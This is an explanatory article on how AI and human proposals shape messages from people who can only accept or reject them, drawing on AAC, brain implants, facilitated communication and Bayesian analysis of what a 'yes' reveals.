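# How AI suggestions shape what people say when they can only accept or reject them

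## What a yes or no can tell a system about what someone means

In an accept/reject channel, a person can only confirm or decline what someone or something else proposes. Some people depend on one because a stroke or paralysing illness has left them unable to speak and with only one reliable movement, such as a blink. Others use something close to one for part of the day, when they tap a suggested reply on a phone, let autocomplete finish a sentence, or approve the next command of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The system proposes a word, sentence, draft or action, and the user, the person on whose behalf it speaks, writes or acts, answers yes or no. Both shape the resulting message, but a reader cannot see how much each contributed.

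The difficulty is older than AI. *Co-Constructing Meaning in Conversations With an Aphasic Man* (Goodwin, 1995) analyses a video of breakfast in the home of Rob, a New York lawyer who could say only "yes", "no" and "and" after a stroke. A nurse asked whether he would like toast. Rob wanted an English muffin, which is similar and also eaten toasted. He said yes, with the tone that speakers use in the middle of a list, then added "uh no" and rocked his raised hand from side to side. A plain yes would have brought him toast, and a plain no might have sent the nurse looking for cereal or eggs. Rob could use tone, gaze and gesture to mark his yes as provisional, and two people in the room were trying to work out what he wanted. With only a yes button and a no button, a man in his position might well press yes, since toast is closer to a muffin than cereal is, and the log would then record that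 he had asked for toast.

### Intent, assent and authorship

Intent is what the user wanted to say or have done before seeing the proposal, to the extent that they had decided. Assent is accepting a proposal, for whatever reason. Authorship is being the source of a message's content, rather than only permitting it. Rob wanted a muffin, and when his wife eventually asked "English muffin?", the words were hers and his yes was assent. The message was faithful, meaning that it matched his intent in content, stance and emphasis. A message can be faithful even if the user wrote none of it, and a user can assent to a message that isn't faithful.

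People accept suggestions for many reasons other than a match with what they mean. In *It's Complicated*, a paper on evaluating AI in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the methods and devices used by people who cannot rely on speech, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) expect users to settle at times for a "close-enough" prediction, and perhaps to accept longer predictions as they tire. These are specialists' expectations and are not based on measurements. Kane et al. (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, point to research in which AAC users gave up some control to get a humorous remark out in time. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that writers who could also type freely sometimes kept suggestions that merely did not contradict them.

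Some evidence suggests that people think harder when they reject a suggestion than when they accept one. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), people accepted or rejected AI suggestions for an academic text and wrote down why. When the AI suggested an interpretation of results, people who accepted it most often gave a vague endorsement with no specific reason (15 cases), while people cited a logical flaw in 22 rejections.

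Authorship is just as hard to judge from the outside. *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person study of AI-powered AAC, cites research by Draxler and colleagues in which people often did not feel that they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. A signature, like a click, shows that someone adopted the words but not where they came from.

### Four channels

How much a yes reveals about what a user means depends on what else the user could have done. If the user can only answer yes or no, rejecting a suggestion leaves them with silence or the system's next guess. A menu lets the user choose among several suggestions and usually decline them all. If the user can also edit, they can accept a suggestion and then correct it. If they can also enter free text, they can ignore the suggestions and write something else.

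When a user could easily have edited a suggestion but accepted it unchanged, the acceptance is better evidence that the suggestion matched what they meant. This depends on whether they could realistically have made the edit. Frisch and colleagues note that speech runs at more than 150 words a minute, while some text-based AAC systems produce about two. For someone who writes at that speed, a text box next to the accept button makes little difference in live conversation.

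People tend to choose from the options they are given, even when they can easily give a different answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which issue mattered most to people's vote. Some respondents heard five options and could volunteer another. Of these, 58% chose the economy and 8% gave an answer that was not on the list. Others answered in their own words, and 35% of them named the economy, while 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. Because the two versions went to different people, the results can't show which individuals would have changed their answer. But the gap between 8% and 43% suggests that about a third of the respondents who heard the list chose an item from it when they would otherwise have named something else.

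Another weakness of agree-or-disagree survey questions, which allow only the equivalent of a yes or no, is that some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, more so when an interviewer is present. Pew Research Center considers it better practice to have respondents choose between alternative statements instead.

### Reading an acceptance with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Applied to a yes, it reads:

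P(intent | accept) = P(intent) × P(accept | intent) / P(accept)

The vertical bar means "given". P(intent), the prior, is the system's estimate of how likely each possible message is before the user responds. P(accept | intent) is the chance that a user with that intent would accept this proposal. The denominator is the same for every intent, so the result is proportional to the prior times the chance of acceptance.

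Suppose an AAC user is answering an invitation and only three messages are possible: (A) "I'd love to come", (B) "I'll come, but only for an hour", and (C) "I'd rather stay at home". The system proposes A. Users who mean A nearly always accept it, those who mean B often do because it is close, and those who mean C rarely do. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Intent | Prior | Chance of accepting A | Prior × chance | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
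|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.350 | 53.4% | 43.5% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 3.1% | 52.2% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.655, so users accept the proposal 65.5% of the time. But A was the intent in only 43.5% of those acceptances, and B is still the most likely intent after a yes to A. A designer who judges the proposal by its acceptance rate would therefore overestimate how often it matches what users mean. A yes nearly rules out C, so the system can conclude that the user is probably coming, but the yes provides very little information about how long the user wants to stay.

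Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers, such as a coin toss, so a single yes or no can never carry more than one bit. For several possibilities with probabilities p, the uncertainty is the sum of −p × log₂ p. For the three priors, this is 1.49 bits. A yes leaves 1.16 bits and a no leaves 1.21, for an average of 1.18 when weighted by how often each occurs. The click therefore carries about 0.31 bits, roughly a fifth of the amount needed for certainty.

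A stricter user has a higher acceptance threshold, meaning that a proposal must match the intent more closely before the user accepts it. Such a user might accept A with probability 0.95 when meaning A, 0.1 when meaning B and 0.02 when meaning C. The acceptance rate, the usual measure of success, drops by about half, to 33.9%. But a yes now means A in 84% of cases, and the click carries 0.58 bits, nearly twice as much information as before.

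A single yes looks the same from either user. To tell the users apart, a system needs the chance of acceptance for each intent, shown in the middle column of numbers. Estimating that chance requires a separate record of what people meant, in addition to what they accepted. Such records are scarce. Frisch and colleagues call measuring a user's intent a significant methodological challenge, and laboratory studies often avoid it by giving participants a phrase to copy.

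### A choice is evidence relative to the options

Someone who means B might accept A seven times in ten because the only alternative is to say nothing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalise this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every signal a robot can use to learn what a person wants, from a demonstration to a press of the off switch, as a choice from a set of options. Each option gets a weight of exp(β × reward), where the reward is how much the person values the outcome and β is how reliably the person picks the best option. The chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A low β describes a satisficer, someone content with an option near the best. On this model, pressing the off switch is evidence that the person prefers stopping to what the robot was about to do, but not that stopping was the best thing the robot could have done.

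In the model, offering a second sentence makes a user's choice more informative. If silence has a weight of 1, an acceptance probability of 0.95 corresponds to a weight of 19 for the proposed sentence, 0.7 to a weight of 2.33, and 0.1 to a weight of 0.11. Suppose the system now offers B alongside A, and preferences are symmetric, so that people who mean A find B as tolerable as people who mean B find A, and people who mean C dislike both equally. Sentence A and users' tolerance for it are unchanged, but someone who means B now faces weights of 19 for B, 2.33 for A and 1 for silence, and picks A about 10% of the time instead of 70%. When a user does pick A, it is what they meant in 78% of cases, up from 43.5% when A was the only suggestion.

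All of this depends on the system having a correct list of the options the user had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when that list is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she didn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A communication aid makes the same mistake if its designers assume that anyone who accepted A could have typed B. It will put the probability that the person meant A at 78%, when the correct figure is 43.5%.

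The harm this does varies. Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch on simulated people in small grid worlds, and the median loss was zero for every kind. The losses were by far the worst when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person, and the person's actual options only partly overlapped with the others the robot assumed. Someone who cannot type is in a similar position when using software made for people who can.

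A no is ambiguous too. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who can only accept or reject edits, and they let the answer depend on how hard the edit is to judge as well as on how good it is:

P(accept) = σ(κ × [ΔV − ρ × g(d)])

Here ΔV is how much better the user would find the new version, d is the size of the change, g(d) is the effort of evaluating a change that large, ρ is how much that effort matters to this user, and κ is how sharply the user responds to the balance between improvement and effort. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A user may reject an excellent paragraph because reading it would take too much effort, and a system would then be wrong to record the rejection as dislike.

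The proposals users are most likely to accept may therefore not be the ones that teach the system most. In the case that Zhu and colleagues plot, the user accepts a change of size 2 half the time, but a response reveals most about ρ at a size of about 3, which the user accepts only about 17% of the time. A system built to collect acceptances would avoid these more informative proposals. The result rests on a proof and simulations, with an assumed link between size and effort, and no human users took part.

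### Intents that no proposal contains

Bayes' rule multiplies an intent's prior probability by the likelihood of the user's answer, so an intent with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the user answers. Suppose the person with the invitation wants to say "Ask my sister first", but the system considers only messages A, B and C. None of them resembles what the user wants to say, so the user declines all three. The system's probabilities for A, B and C must still add up to one, so it ends up rating a message the user has refused as the most likely. The system can reach an intent with a small prior, but only after many refusals.

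*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, identifies the same limit in menus. Recognising an answer is easier than stating one, but the menu has to contain the answer because the user can't add one that is missing.

Rob's breakfast is an example of such a failure. After the muddled answer about toast, the nurse tried "Cheese?" and "Butter?", and his wife tried "Just jelly?". Rob refused all of them, though he accepted butter for his muffin a little later. In Goodwin's reading of the tape, he was objecting to the whole line of questions, which was based on the assumption that he wanted toast, but a no right after "Butter?" sounds like a no to butter. So his helpers kept suggesting things to spread on toast. He interrupted the sequence by saying no before the nurse had named another item, and then by looking away in visible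 frustration. The nurse went to the refrigerator to show him what was there, and his wife thought of muffins. Software that waits for one click per item would have missed the timing of his no and his look away, and it would have wrongly recorded that he disliked butter.

### When the intent is not settled yet

Used this way, Bayes' rule assumes that the user's intent exists before the proposal and does not change, which is often untrue. Ram and colleagues distinguish details the user is indifferent to, details the user has decided but not conveyed, and details the user has not yet decided but will care about once the alternatives are visible. The person with the invitation may not mind whether the message uses "love to" or "be glad to". The same person may know that an hour is the limit but be unable to get it across, or may not have thought about how long to stay. The system receives the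 same signal in all of these cases if the person accepts "I'd love to come". That sentence leaves out something the person meant if they had already decided on an hour, but if they had not thought about it, they had no intent about the length of the stay for the sentence to match.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who can type freely and asks a chatbot for a personal essay, but finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. When asked what tone would be better, the user cannot answer. The user finds an emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant, and only then realises that the essay should be restrained but still personally revealing. Kim and colleagues model this as discovery, in which the assistant can bring out only preferences that the user was already disposed to have. They acknowledge that people may instead construct an intent entirely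 in the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. Ram and colleagues hold that people do construct their intent when they choose among candidates, so a different set of candidates would have led to a different intent. They also warn that users may mistake a system's suggestion for their own idea.

This distinction changes how many messages count as faithful. In the earlier example of the tolerant user and the single proposal A, half of the people listed under B might not have decided how long to stay. If they adopt whichever version they see first, they accept A with probability 0.95. People who meant A beforehand then make up 40% of all acceptances, or 73% if the undecided also count as having got what they wanted. The clicks alone can't establish which figure is right, and if the system had offered B first, the same undecided people would have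 counted towards B. It is sounder to judge faithfulness only on the points the user had settled and to treat the rest as a question of authorship. For the undecided, the decision to leave out a time limit came from the system, and they accepted it.

Asking people afterwards whether a message was what they meant gives only weak evidence of their earlier intent, and the evidence is weakest when they had no firm view to begin with. Frisch and colleagues suggest a check of this kind, in which AAC users could review their own logs. In an experiment by Wu (2026), reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, fifty people chose the better of two AI-written responses and then typed a justification. On four trials each, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. They failed to flag 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected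 text. These participants were judging unfamiliar text in which they had no stake, and 40% of them showed some awareness that something was wrong. In earlier research on moral attitudes, where people had views of their own to defend, 67% of swaps went undetected.

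## People who can answer only yes or no

Someone with a single reliable movement can write anything if a helper or a machine goes through the options. In partner scanning, a helper offers letters one at a time and the user signals at the right one. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a version one family devised for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. When he could no longer hold his gaze on an eye-tracker's screen, his relatives spelled with him on paper and watched his eyes. Any visible movement meant yes and stillness meant no, so a relative who missed a movement took his yes for a no. As his eye movements shrank, mistakes became more common, and the family eventually gave up the method.

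A device can take the helper's place. Row-column scanning is the usual method for people who operate one switch with a button, a blink or a puff of air. The device lights up a grid of letters one row at a time. The user clicks when the right row is lit, then clicks again to pick the letter as the device steps through that row's columns. In *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon*, Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues (2022) built such a grid with common letters near the top left, where the scan arrives first, and seven predicted words in the top row. Users therefore wait least for what the designers expect them to write. Scanning is still slow, averaging 1.27 words a minute with letters alone and 2.49 with word predictions, according to a survey cited in *A Usability Study of Nomon* (Bonaker, Nel and colleagues, 2023).

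### What an unexpected message costs

The best question splits the remaining probability in half. With eight equally likely messages, the first answer leaves four, the second two and the third one. With an ideal scheme and no errors, a message of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) answers, which is the number of times p must double to reach 1. A message with a probability of 1 in a million takes about 20 answers.

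We can add a fourth message, "Ask my sister first", to the invitation example from the previous section. If the system treats all four messages as equally likely, each takes two answers. If it instead gives "I'll come, but only for an hour" a probability of 1/2, "I'd love to come" 1/4, and the other two 1/8 each, it asks about the most likely message first, then the next, and the four messages take one, two, three and three answers. The average falls from 2 to 1.75, but a person who wants to say "Ask my sister first" now needs three answers instead of two. If the system gave that message a probability of 1 in a million, the person would need 20.

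In 2022, Bonaker and colleagues had thirteen people without motor impairments copy phrases using a switch. They worked the switch by leaning sideways in front of a webcam, which slowed their reactions to roughly those of people who depend on switches. A third of the phrases, which averaged about seven words, contained one word missing from the software's vocabulary, as an unusual name might be. That one word cut the speed of row-column scanning from 3.07 to 1.90 words a minute. Someone composing their own message could avoid the delay by choosing a more predictable word, but a copying test would not show this because participants have to copy the word they are given.

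### Getting a choice out of unreliable clicks

Switch users also mistime their clicks. In one study that the 2023 paper cites, 15% of scans contained a timing error even after the researchers had tuned the settings for each person. In row-column scanning, a mistimed click selects the wrong row or the wrong letter. A slower scan reduces these errors, but every letter takes longer.

*Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch* (Broderick and MacKay, 2009) introduced Nomon, a program that treats each click as evidence of what the user wants rather than as a final choice. A small clock stands beside every letter and predicted word. All the hands turn at the same speed but point in different directions, and the user clicks when the hand beside the option they want passes noon. After each click, the program uses Bayes' rule to update every option's probability, allowing for how precisely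 this user tends to click. It then repositions the hands so that the next click will separate the leading candidates. It selects the leading option once that option is 99 times as probable as the runner-up, a margin meant to keep errors below 1 in 100. After more than ten hours' practice, Broderick generally needed two clicks to make a selection with about 30 clocks on the screen, and she used "undo" three times in 1,714 selections.

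The program learns each person's timing from their earlier selections. This requires assuming that the person wanted any selection they did not promptly undo.

The prior still affects how many clicks a selection takes. Suppose, for illustration, that each well-aimed click makes the wanted option ten times as probable relative to its closest rival. If the two start level, two clicks are enough. An option that starts out 100 times less probable than its rival needs four. One that starts out ten times more probable needs only one, so a single stray click that happens to fit it will also select it. Mistaken selections will therefore tend to be words the system already rated as probable.

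In the 2022 study, people wrote 15% faster with Nomon than with row-column scanning but clicked about 10% more per character, a drawback for anyone who finds clicking tiring. In the 2023 study, seven switch users with motor impairments tried both methods. Most picked pictures faster with Nomon, but the results for writing were mixed. All but one preferred Nomon. An experienced switch user in the 2022 study reached 4.14 words a minute with Nomon but reported writing 13 words a minute with a personal scanning system, which had a very fast scan and abbreviations and word completions chosen for that person's own tasks. Custom shortcuts like these let users write their own phrases quickly while relying less on the software's predictions.

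### Spelling without any movement

The man with ALS was completely locked in when he received a brain implant in March 2019. He could not move any muscle reliably enough to communicate. Surgeons placed two grids of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement. Asking him to attempt or imagine movements produced no usable signal. After almost three months, Chaudhary and colleagues tried auditory neurofeedback. They turned the firing rate of a few recording channels into a tone, and he learned to raise the tone for yes and lower it for no. A synthetic voice then read out groups of letters, followed by the letters in the group he had chosen.

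In the practice blocks right before spelling, he matched 4,936 of 5,700 high and low target tones, or 86.6%. Because the right answer was known in advance, this measures how well he could produce a requested signal, but not how often a spelled message was what he meant. The researchers held sessions on 135 days. On 28 of them he did not match the tones well enough to start spelling, on 63 he spelled nothing intelligible, and on 44, about a third, he produced intelligible text at about one character a minute.

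Errors increase the number of answers each message takes. If a fraction a of the answers is correct and the rest are wrong at random, each answer carries at most 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits. At 86.6% accuracy that is 0.43 bits, so the 1-in-a-million message takes about 46 answers instead of 20. At 70% it takes about 168. At 50% the answers carry no information.

Asking twice is a simple defence against a noisy signal. According to *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024), the man had to choose each group and each letter twice, once to identify it and once to confirm it. If his errors were independent and as common as in the tone practice, a wrong option would pass both steps 1.8% of the time, but the right one would pass only 75% of the time. Asking twice does not help when he deliberately chose a letter because a shorter or easier word would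 do.

The best evidence that he was communicating is what he wrote. He asked to hear an album by the band Tool, loud, and told his carers to keep his head straight. He also suggested that the researchers turn on word recognition. The speller offered about 30 options at each step, so random selection would produce a particular six-letter word about once in 730 million attempts. The evidence has weaknesses, because three of the paper's authors judged which texts were intelligible, relatives or experimenters settled the meaning of misspelled ones, and the study had only one patient. Even so, a generous reader could hardly have found requests this long and specific in random letters. He also correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's on his first three days with the speller.

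### How chance answers can pass for communication

Five years earlier, some of the same researchers had made a larger claim on much weaker evidence. In *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (2017), Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues reported that four completely locked-in patients could answer questions by thinking yes or no. A cap shone near-infrared light into the head to measure blood oxygen in the brain, and software classified each response as yes or no, reportedly with more than 70% accuracy. The patients could not spell or add anything. According to press material reproduced in PsyPost's *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* (2017), they said they were happy.

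*Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (Spüler, 2019) reanalysed the published data and found no difference between the yes and no responses. The original test had averaged each measuring channel over all trials and sessions, then treated the channels as separate evidence. But channels on the same head record much the same signal. If chance pushed the average for "yes" slightly above the average for "no", nearly all the channels showed it, and their agreement made the difference look reliable. When Spüler randomly shuffled the yes and no labels, which should have destroyed any real effect, the test still found a significant difference in all ten shuffles.

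When Spüler trained software to tell yes from no answers, it was right 49.4% of the time and did no better than chance on any of the 42 days. He lacked some of the original data and settings, so he could not explain how the researchers had reached more than 70% accuracy during live sessions.

Small samples can mislead even when the statistics are sound. Someone tossing a coin gets at least eight out of ten yes/no questions right 5.5% of the time. Over twenty such sessions, there is about a two in three chance that at least one scores this well, so a researcher who reports only the good sessions can make random answers look like communication. Reading answers from blood-oxygen signals in the brain works poorly even in people who are certainly able to answer. In *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses*, eighteen healthy volunteers answered six questions,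 five times each. Average accuracy was 67% with the better of two measures, after the researchers had combined all five repetitions.

Software that fills in the rest of a message makes the problem worse. In *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems*, Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary (2018) proposed a system for patients whose answers were supposedly 70% accurate. A neural network would guess the patient's statement from a series of yes/no answers. If the answers are in fact random, they carry no information about what the patient wants to say, but a program that always gives its best guess will still produce a grammatical, plausible statement that comes entirely from the system.

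The German Research Foundation (DFG), which funded the work, investigated after Spüler raised the alarm. DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reports its committee's findings that the researchers had not filmed every examination as they had stated, had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out a large amount of data without making that clear. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2019), withdrew the paper in December. Niels Birbaumer, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that he stood by the studies. He sued, and a 2022 settlement with DFG shortened his sanctions without a final court ruling on the facts. DFG never ruled on whether completely locked-in people can communicate. Chaudhary is also first author and Birbaumer last author on the 2022 implant study, which is a good reason to want an independent team to repeat it. However, that study reports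 spelled messages, which are a different kind of evidence from a classifier's reading of an answer as yes.

### Speech implants

With a speech implant, the user supplies the words by trying to speak or vividly imagining speaking. Electrodes record activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. Software estimates which sounds the user was attempting, and a language model turns them into likely words, using its estimate of which words tend to occur together. The user answers yes or no only at the end, when they can accept or reject the sentence.

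*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes a leading trial in which a man in his forties with ALS and severely slurred speech had 256 electrodes implanted. After half an hour of training data, the system got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2%. It later reached 97.5% and was still at that level more than eight months after surgery. The words appeared on a screen before a synthetic copy of his former voice spoke them, so he could check them first.

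At 97.5% accuracy, one word in 40 is wrong. If errors are independent, about 22% of ten-word sentences contain at least one. A user who reads the screen should notice when "I can't come" becomes "I can come". Smaller changes, such as a politer verb or a missing "probably", are easier to let through because rejecting the sentence means saying it again. A language model also makes errors harder to spot, because it favours likely word sequences and its mistakes tend to come out as ordinary sentences. By contrast, anyone could see that something had gone wrong when the locked-in man spelled "kop?f immerlqz gerad" for "head always straight". Researchers can't count how many of these ordinary-looking mistakes users approve in free conversation, because there is no separate record of what the user meant.

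More recent work suggests that a device could display words the user never meant to say. NPR's *These brain implants speak your mind* (2025) reports a study in *Cell* which found that implants built for attempted speech can also pick up a person's inner monologue. Decoding inner speech could make communication faster and less tiring, but it could also put private thoughts on the screen. Even if the device waited for the user's confirmation before speaking, anyone looking at the screen could already have read the thought.

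*Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, a 2026 review, considers future uses of speech decoding for patients whose consciousness is impaired. Confirmation helps least with these patients, because nobody can tell whether a decoded yes is an answer without knowing whether the patient is aware. A fluent sentence is also little evidence of awareness, since the language model would make it fluent anyway.

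### Whether a veto makes the words one's own

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) discuss devices then in development that would speak continuously, without a draft to approve. They distinguish executory control (deciding whether anything gets said), guidance control (shaping the wording along the way), and veto control (stopping the speech once it has begun). They argue that guidance matters more for speech than for movement, because a person in a brain-controlled wheelchair may not care which path it takes across the room, but people care how they word what they say.

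Speakers often start with what Maslen and Rainey call "hazy intentions". They know that they want to agree or object but find the words only as they speak, so it is hard to say what sentence would be accurate. Maslen and Rainey therefore base ownership on endorsement. A sentence belongs to the user if she would stand by it after reflection, knowing that the device helped produce it, either because it fits her values, desires and beliefs or because she could give other reasons for it. She may own words the device predicted, just as people accept someone else's words when they say "you took the words out of my mouth". Even a sentence that matches her thought exactly may be one she disowns, such as an intrusive thought that the device spoke aloud.

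Maslen and Rainey recommend a veto as a safeguard but do not equate it with ownership. Someone could argue that a sentence the user doesn't veto is the user's own, because the user heard it, could have stopped it and did not, and we hold other speakers to their words on no better grounds. Asking for more might seem to set a higher standard for disabled people than for everyone else.

But the sentence can influence the user's judgement of whether it is what she meant. As Maslen and Rainey point out, people partly learn what they think by hearing themselves say it, and a device can add content that the user experiences as her own. She may fail to object because the output has changed what she believes she meant. Reflection afterwards doesn't solve this. Someone who is sociable but tires easily could sincerely endorse both "I'd love to come" and "I'd rather stay at home". Both fit her character,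 and a model trained on her old messages could produce either. If she was undecided, whichever one the device produced would be hers in Maslen and Rainey's sense, but the device would have determined which one she said. Not vetoing a sentence is even weaker evidence that she chose it, since she may have been too slow or too tired to object.

A device can also influence which words users choose for themselves. Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, argues that skilled users will learn which words the device handles well and pick those. They may stand by what they said, but they worded it that way partly because of the device. Rainey concludes that speech through such a device is better understood as a new way of communicating than as ordinary speech by other means. Users of a scanning grid face the same pressure, because predictable words take less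 effort to select. This hardly matters when someone wants the head of the bed raised, but it could matter a great deal in a message about medical treatment.

For important decisions, Maslen and Rainey accept that carers and doctors may need a stricter check than endorsement. The locked-in man, for example, agreed to his operation with eye movements while he still could. Two of the doctors visited him at home and discussed it at length with his wife and sister, who then gave written permission. A family judge reviewed the documents and visited him before allowing the surgery.

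## Facilitated communication and tests of who wrote the message

In facilitated communication (FC), a helper called a facilitator supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person who is pointing at letters. In principle, the user can say much more than yes or no, because someone who can point to any letter can write anything. But the facilitator can move the user's arm, whereas the relatives who spelled with the locked-in man could misread his eyes but not move them. A sentence typed through FC may therefore contain nothing from the user, not even assent.

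Rosemary Crossley first used facilitated communication (FC) in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, with teenagers who had cerebral palsy, according to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (2021). Douglas Biklen, who founded the American movement, published his first article on FC in the Harvard Educational Review. Education Week (1992) reported that by the summer of 1992 the same journal was printing a long debate over whether the method was valid. Two Australian psychologists argued that some assistants were cueing their clients or moving their hands, and Biklen replied that their analysis was flawed.

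Supporters of FC believed that many nonspeaking autistic people understood language well but could not control their movements well enough to speak or type. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* (Heyworth and colleagues, 2022), which defends the method, describes a facilitator who steadies the arm, holds back impulsive typing, gives encouragement and withdraws the physical support as the user improves. According to Baker's *Facilitated Communication*, thousands of people took workshops and bought equipment in the early 1990s, and children who had shown no sign of reading seemed to write poetry and solve complex maths problems. About 8% of the children also typed that someone had sexually abused them, but only when a facilitator was helping.

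### Showing the facilitator a different picture

A message-passing test separates what the user knows from what the facilitator knows. Suppose the tester shows the user a picture of a key and the facilitator a picture of a cup, and neither sees the other's picture. If the typed answer is "key", the information came from the user, and if it is "cup", it came from the facilitator. When both have seen the key, a correct answer doesn't show whose knowledge it came from, because either of them could have supplied it. The same problem applies to nearly all everyday conversation between people who know each other well.

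In 1992, lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist, to examine allegations against the father and brother of a 16-year-old autistic girl, which she had typed with a facilitator. Shane showed the girl and the facilitator pictures that sometimes matched and sometimes did not. Every object she identified correctly was one the facilitator had seen, according to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer.

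Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues ran one of the first controlled American studies, published in 1993, at a residential centre in Schenectady, New York. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website that campaigns against FC, describes the procedure in detail. The researchers expected to show that the method worked. They chose the centre's 12 most competent FC users, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations, and nine facilitators who firmly believed in it. The users had to name or describe pictures of familiar objects under three conditions:

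- The user saw a picture and typed with a facilitator who had not seen it.
- The user saw a picture and typed without physical support, though the facilitator could encourage them aloud.
- The user and the facilitator each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes not, and the user typed with support.

Staff who did not know FC judged the answers. In the study's 180 trials, they found no clearly correct answer to a picture that only the user had seen. When the user and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct names were for the facilitator's picture, according to the study's abstract in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. The users still produced plenty of answers, including unintelligible strings and correctly spelled words unrelated to their pictures.

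Before the study, all 12 users had typed, with their facilitators, that they agreed to take part. Wheeler and colleagues also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee, because the typed agreement was reliable only if FC worked, which they were about to test. For the same reason, asking users through FC whether it works cannot show that it does.

Other teams got similar results. Eberlin and colleagues (1993) tested 21 autistic people before and after 20 hours of training, and none showed unexpected literacy when the facilitator could neither see nor hear the questions. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested 11 pairs in familiar surroundings with staff they knew. The pairs answered correctly when the facilitator knew the answers, but gave only three correct or partly correct answers when the facilitator did not know them or could not see the keyboard. In a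 1995 study by Crews and colleagues, however, two of eight users seemed to convey some messages, although the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review by Schlosser and colleagues for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Four years later, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues' *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018* looked for newer experiments on authorship and found none. Of the 18 papers it included, 15 were commentaries and three were qualitative studies that assumed that users wrote the messages. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) holds that facilitated communication should not be used and that its output should not be treated as the disabled person's communication. ASHA's *Facilitated Communication*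 (2018) lists as many as 19 other organisations with similar positions, and exempts people who type independently. Hemsley and Schlosser worked on both reviews and sat on ASHA's committee, so the reviews and ASHA's position are not independent of each other. But many separate teams ran the underlying experiments, and nearly all the results indicate that facilitators controlled the messages.

### How a sincere facilitator can write without knowing it

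The facilitators in Schenectady were devastated by the results. Researchers attribute such cases to ideomotor movements, small muscle movements that people make without noticing when they expect or imagine an action. A facilitator who expects the next letter to be "p" pushes slightly towards it and feels as if the user's hand is moving there by itself. Each letter makes the next easier to guess. In Bayesian terms, the facilitator supplies both the prior and the evidence meant to correct it.

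Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) tested this idea in five experiments, which *Controlled Studies*, another page on the campaigning site, summarises. They first asked 64 students to answer questions at random, even if they knew the answers. The students still got the easy questions right more often than chance, and were only partly aware of it. In a second experiment, offering people money to answer randomly made no significant difference.

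In the third experiment, 19 people acted as facilitators, trying to sense a partner's muscle movements and answer questions on the partner's behalf. The partner was working with the researchers and had not heard the questions. The facilitators still did much better on easy questions than on hard ones, which means the knowledge was theirs, yet they credited the partner with considerable influence. Those who believed in FC gave the partner more credit. In a further experiment, a film for or against FC could change that belief.

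In Wu's swap experiment, described earlier, many people mistook a choice they had not made for one they had. Wegner's participants made the opposite mistake and attributed their own answers to someone else. A facilitator's honest report that the words came from the user is therefore weak evidence that they did.

Kezuka (1997) used a strain gauge, which measures force, and found that a facilitator applied force around the correct key. In a later experiment with people who had no disability, helpers unknowingly pushed hard enough to move a partner's hand to the right answer.

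### Objections to the tests

In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) argue that message-passing tests can underestimate nonspeaking people. Children who talk get years of practice telling adults things the adults don't know. Nonspeaking children get much less, and letterboard training uses material that the assistant knows. An unfamiliar test and high anxiety could make the task even harder.

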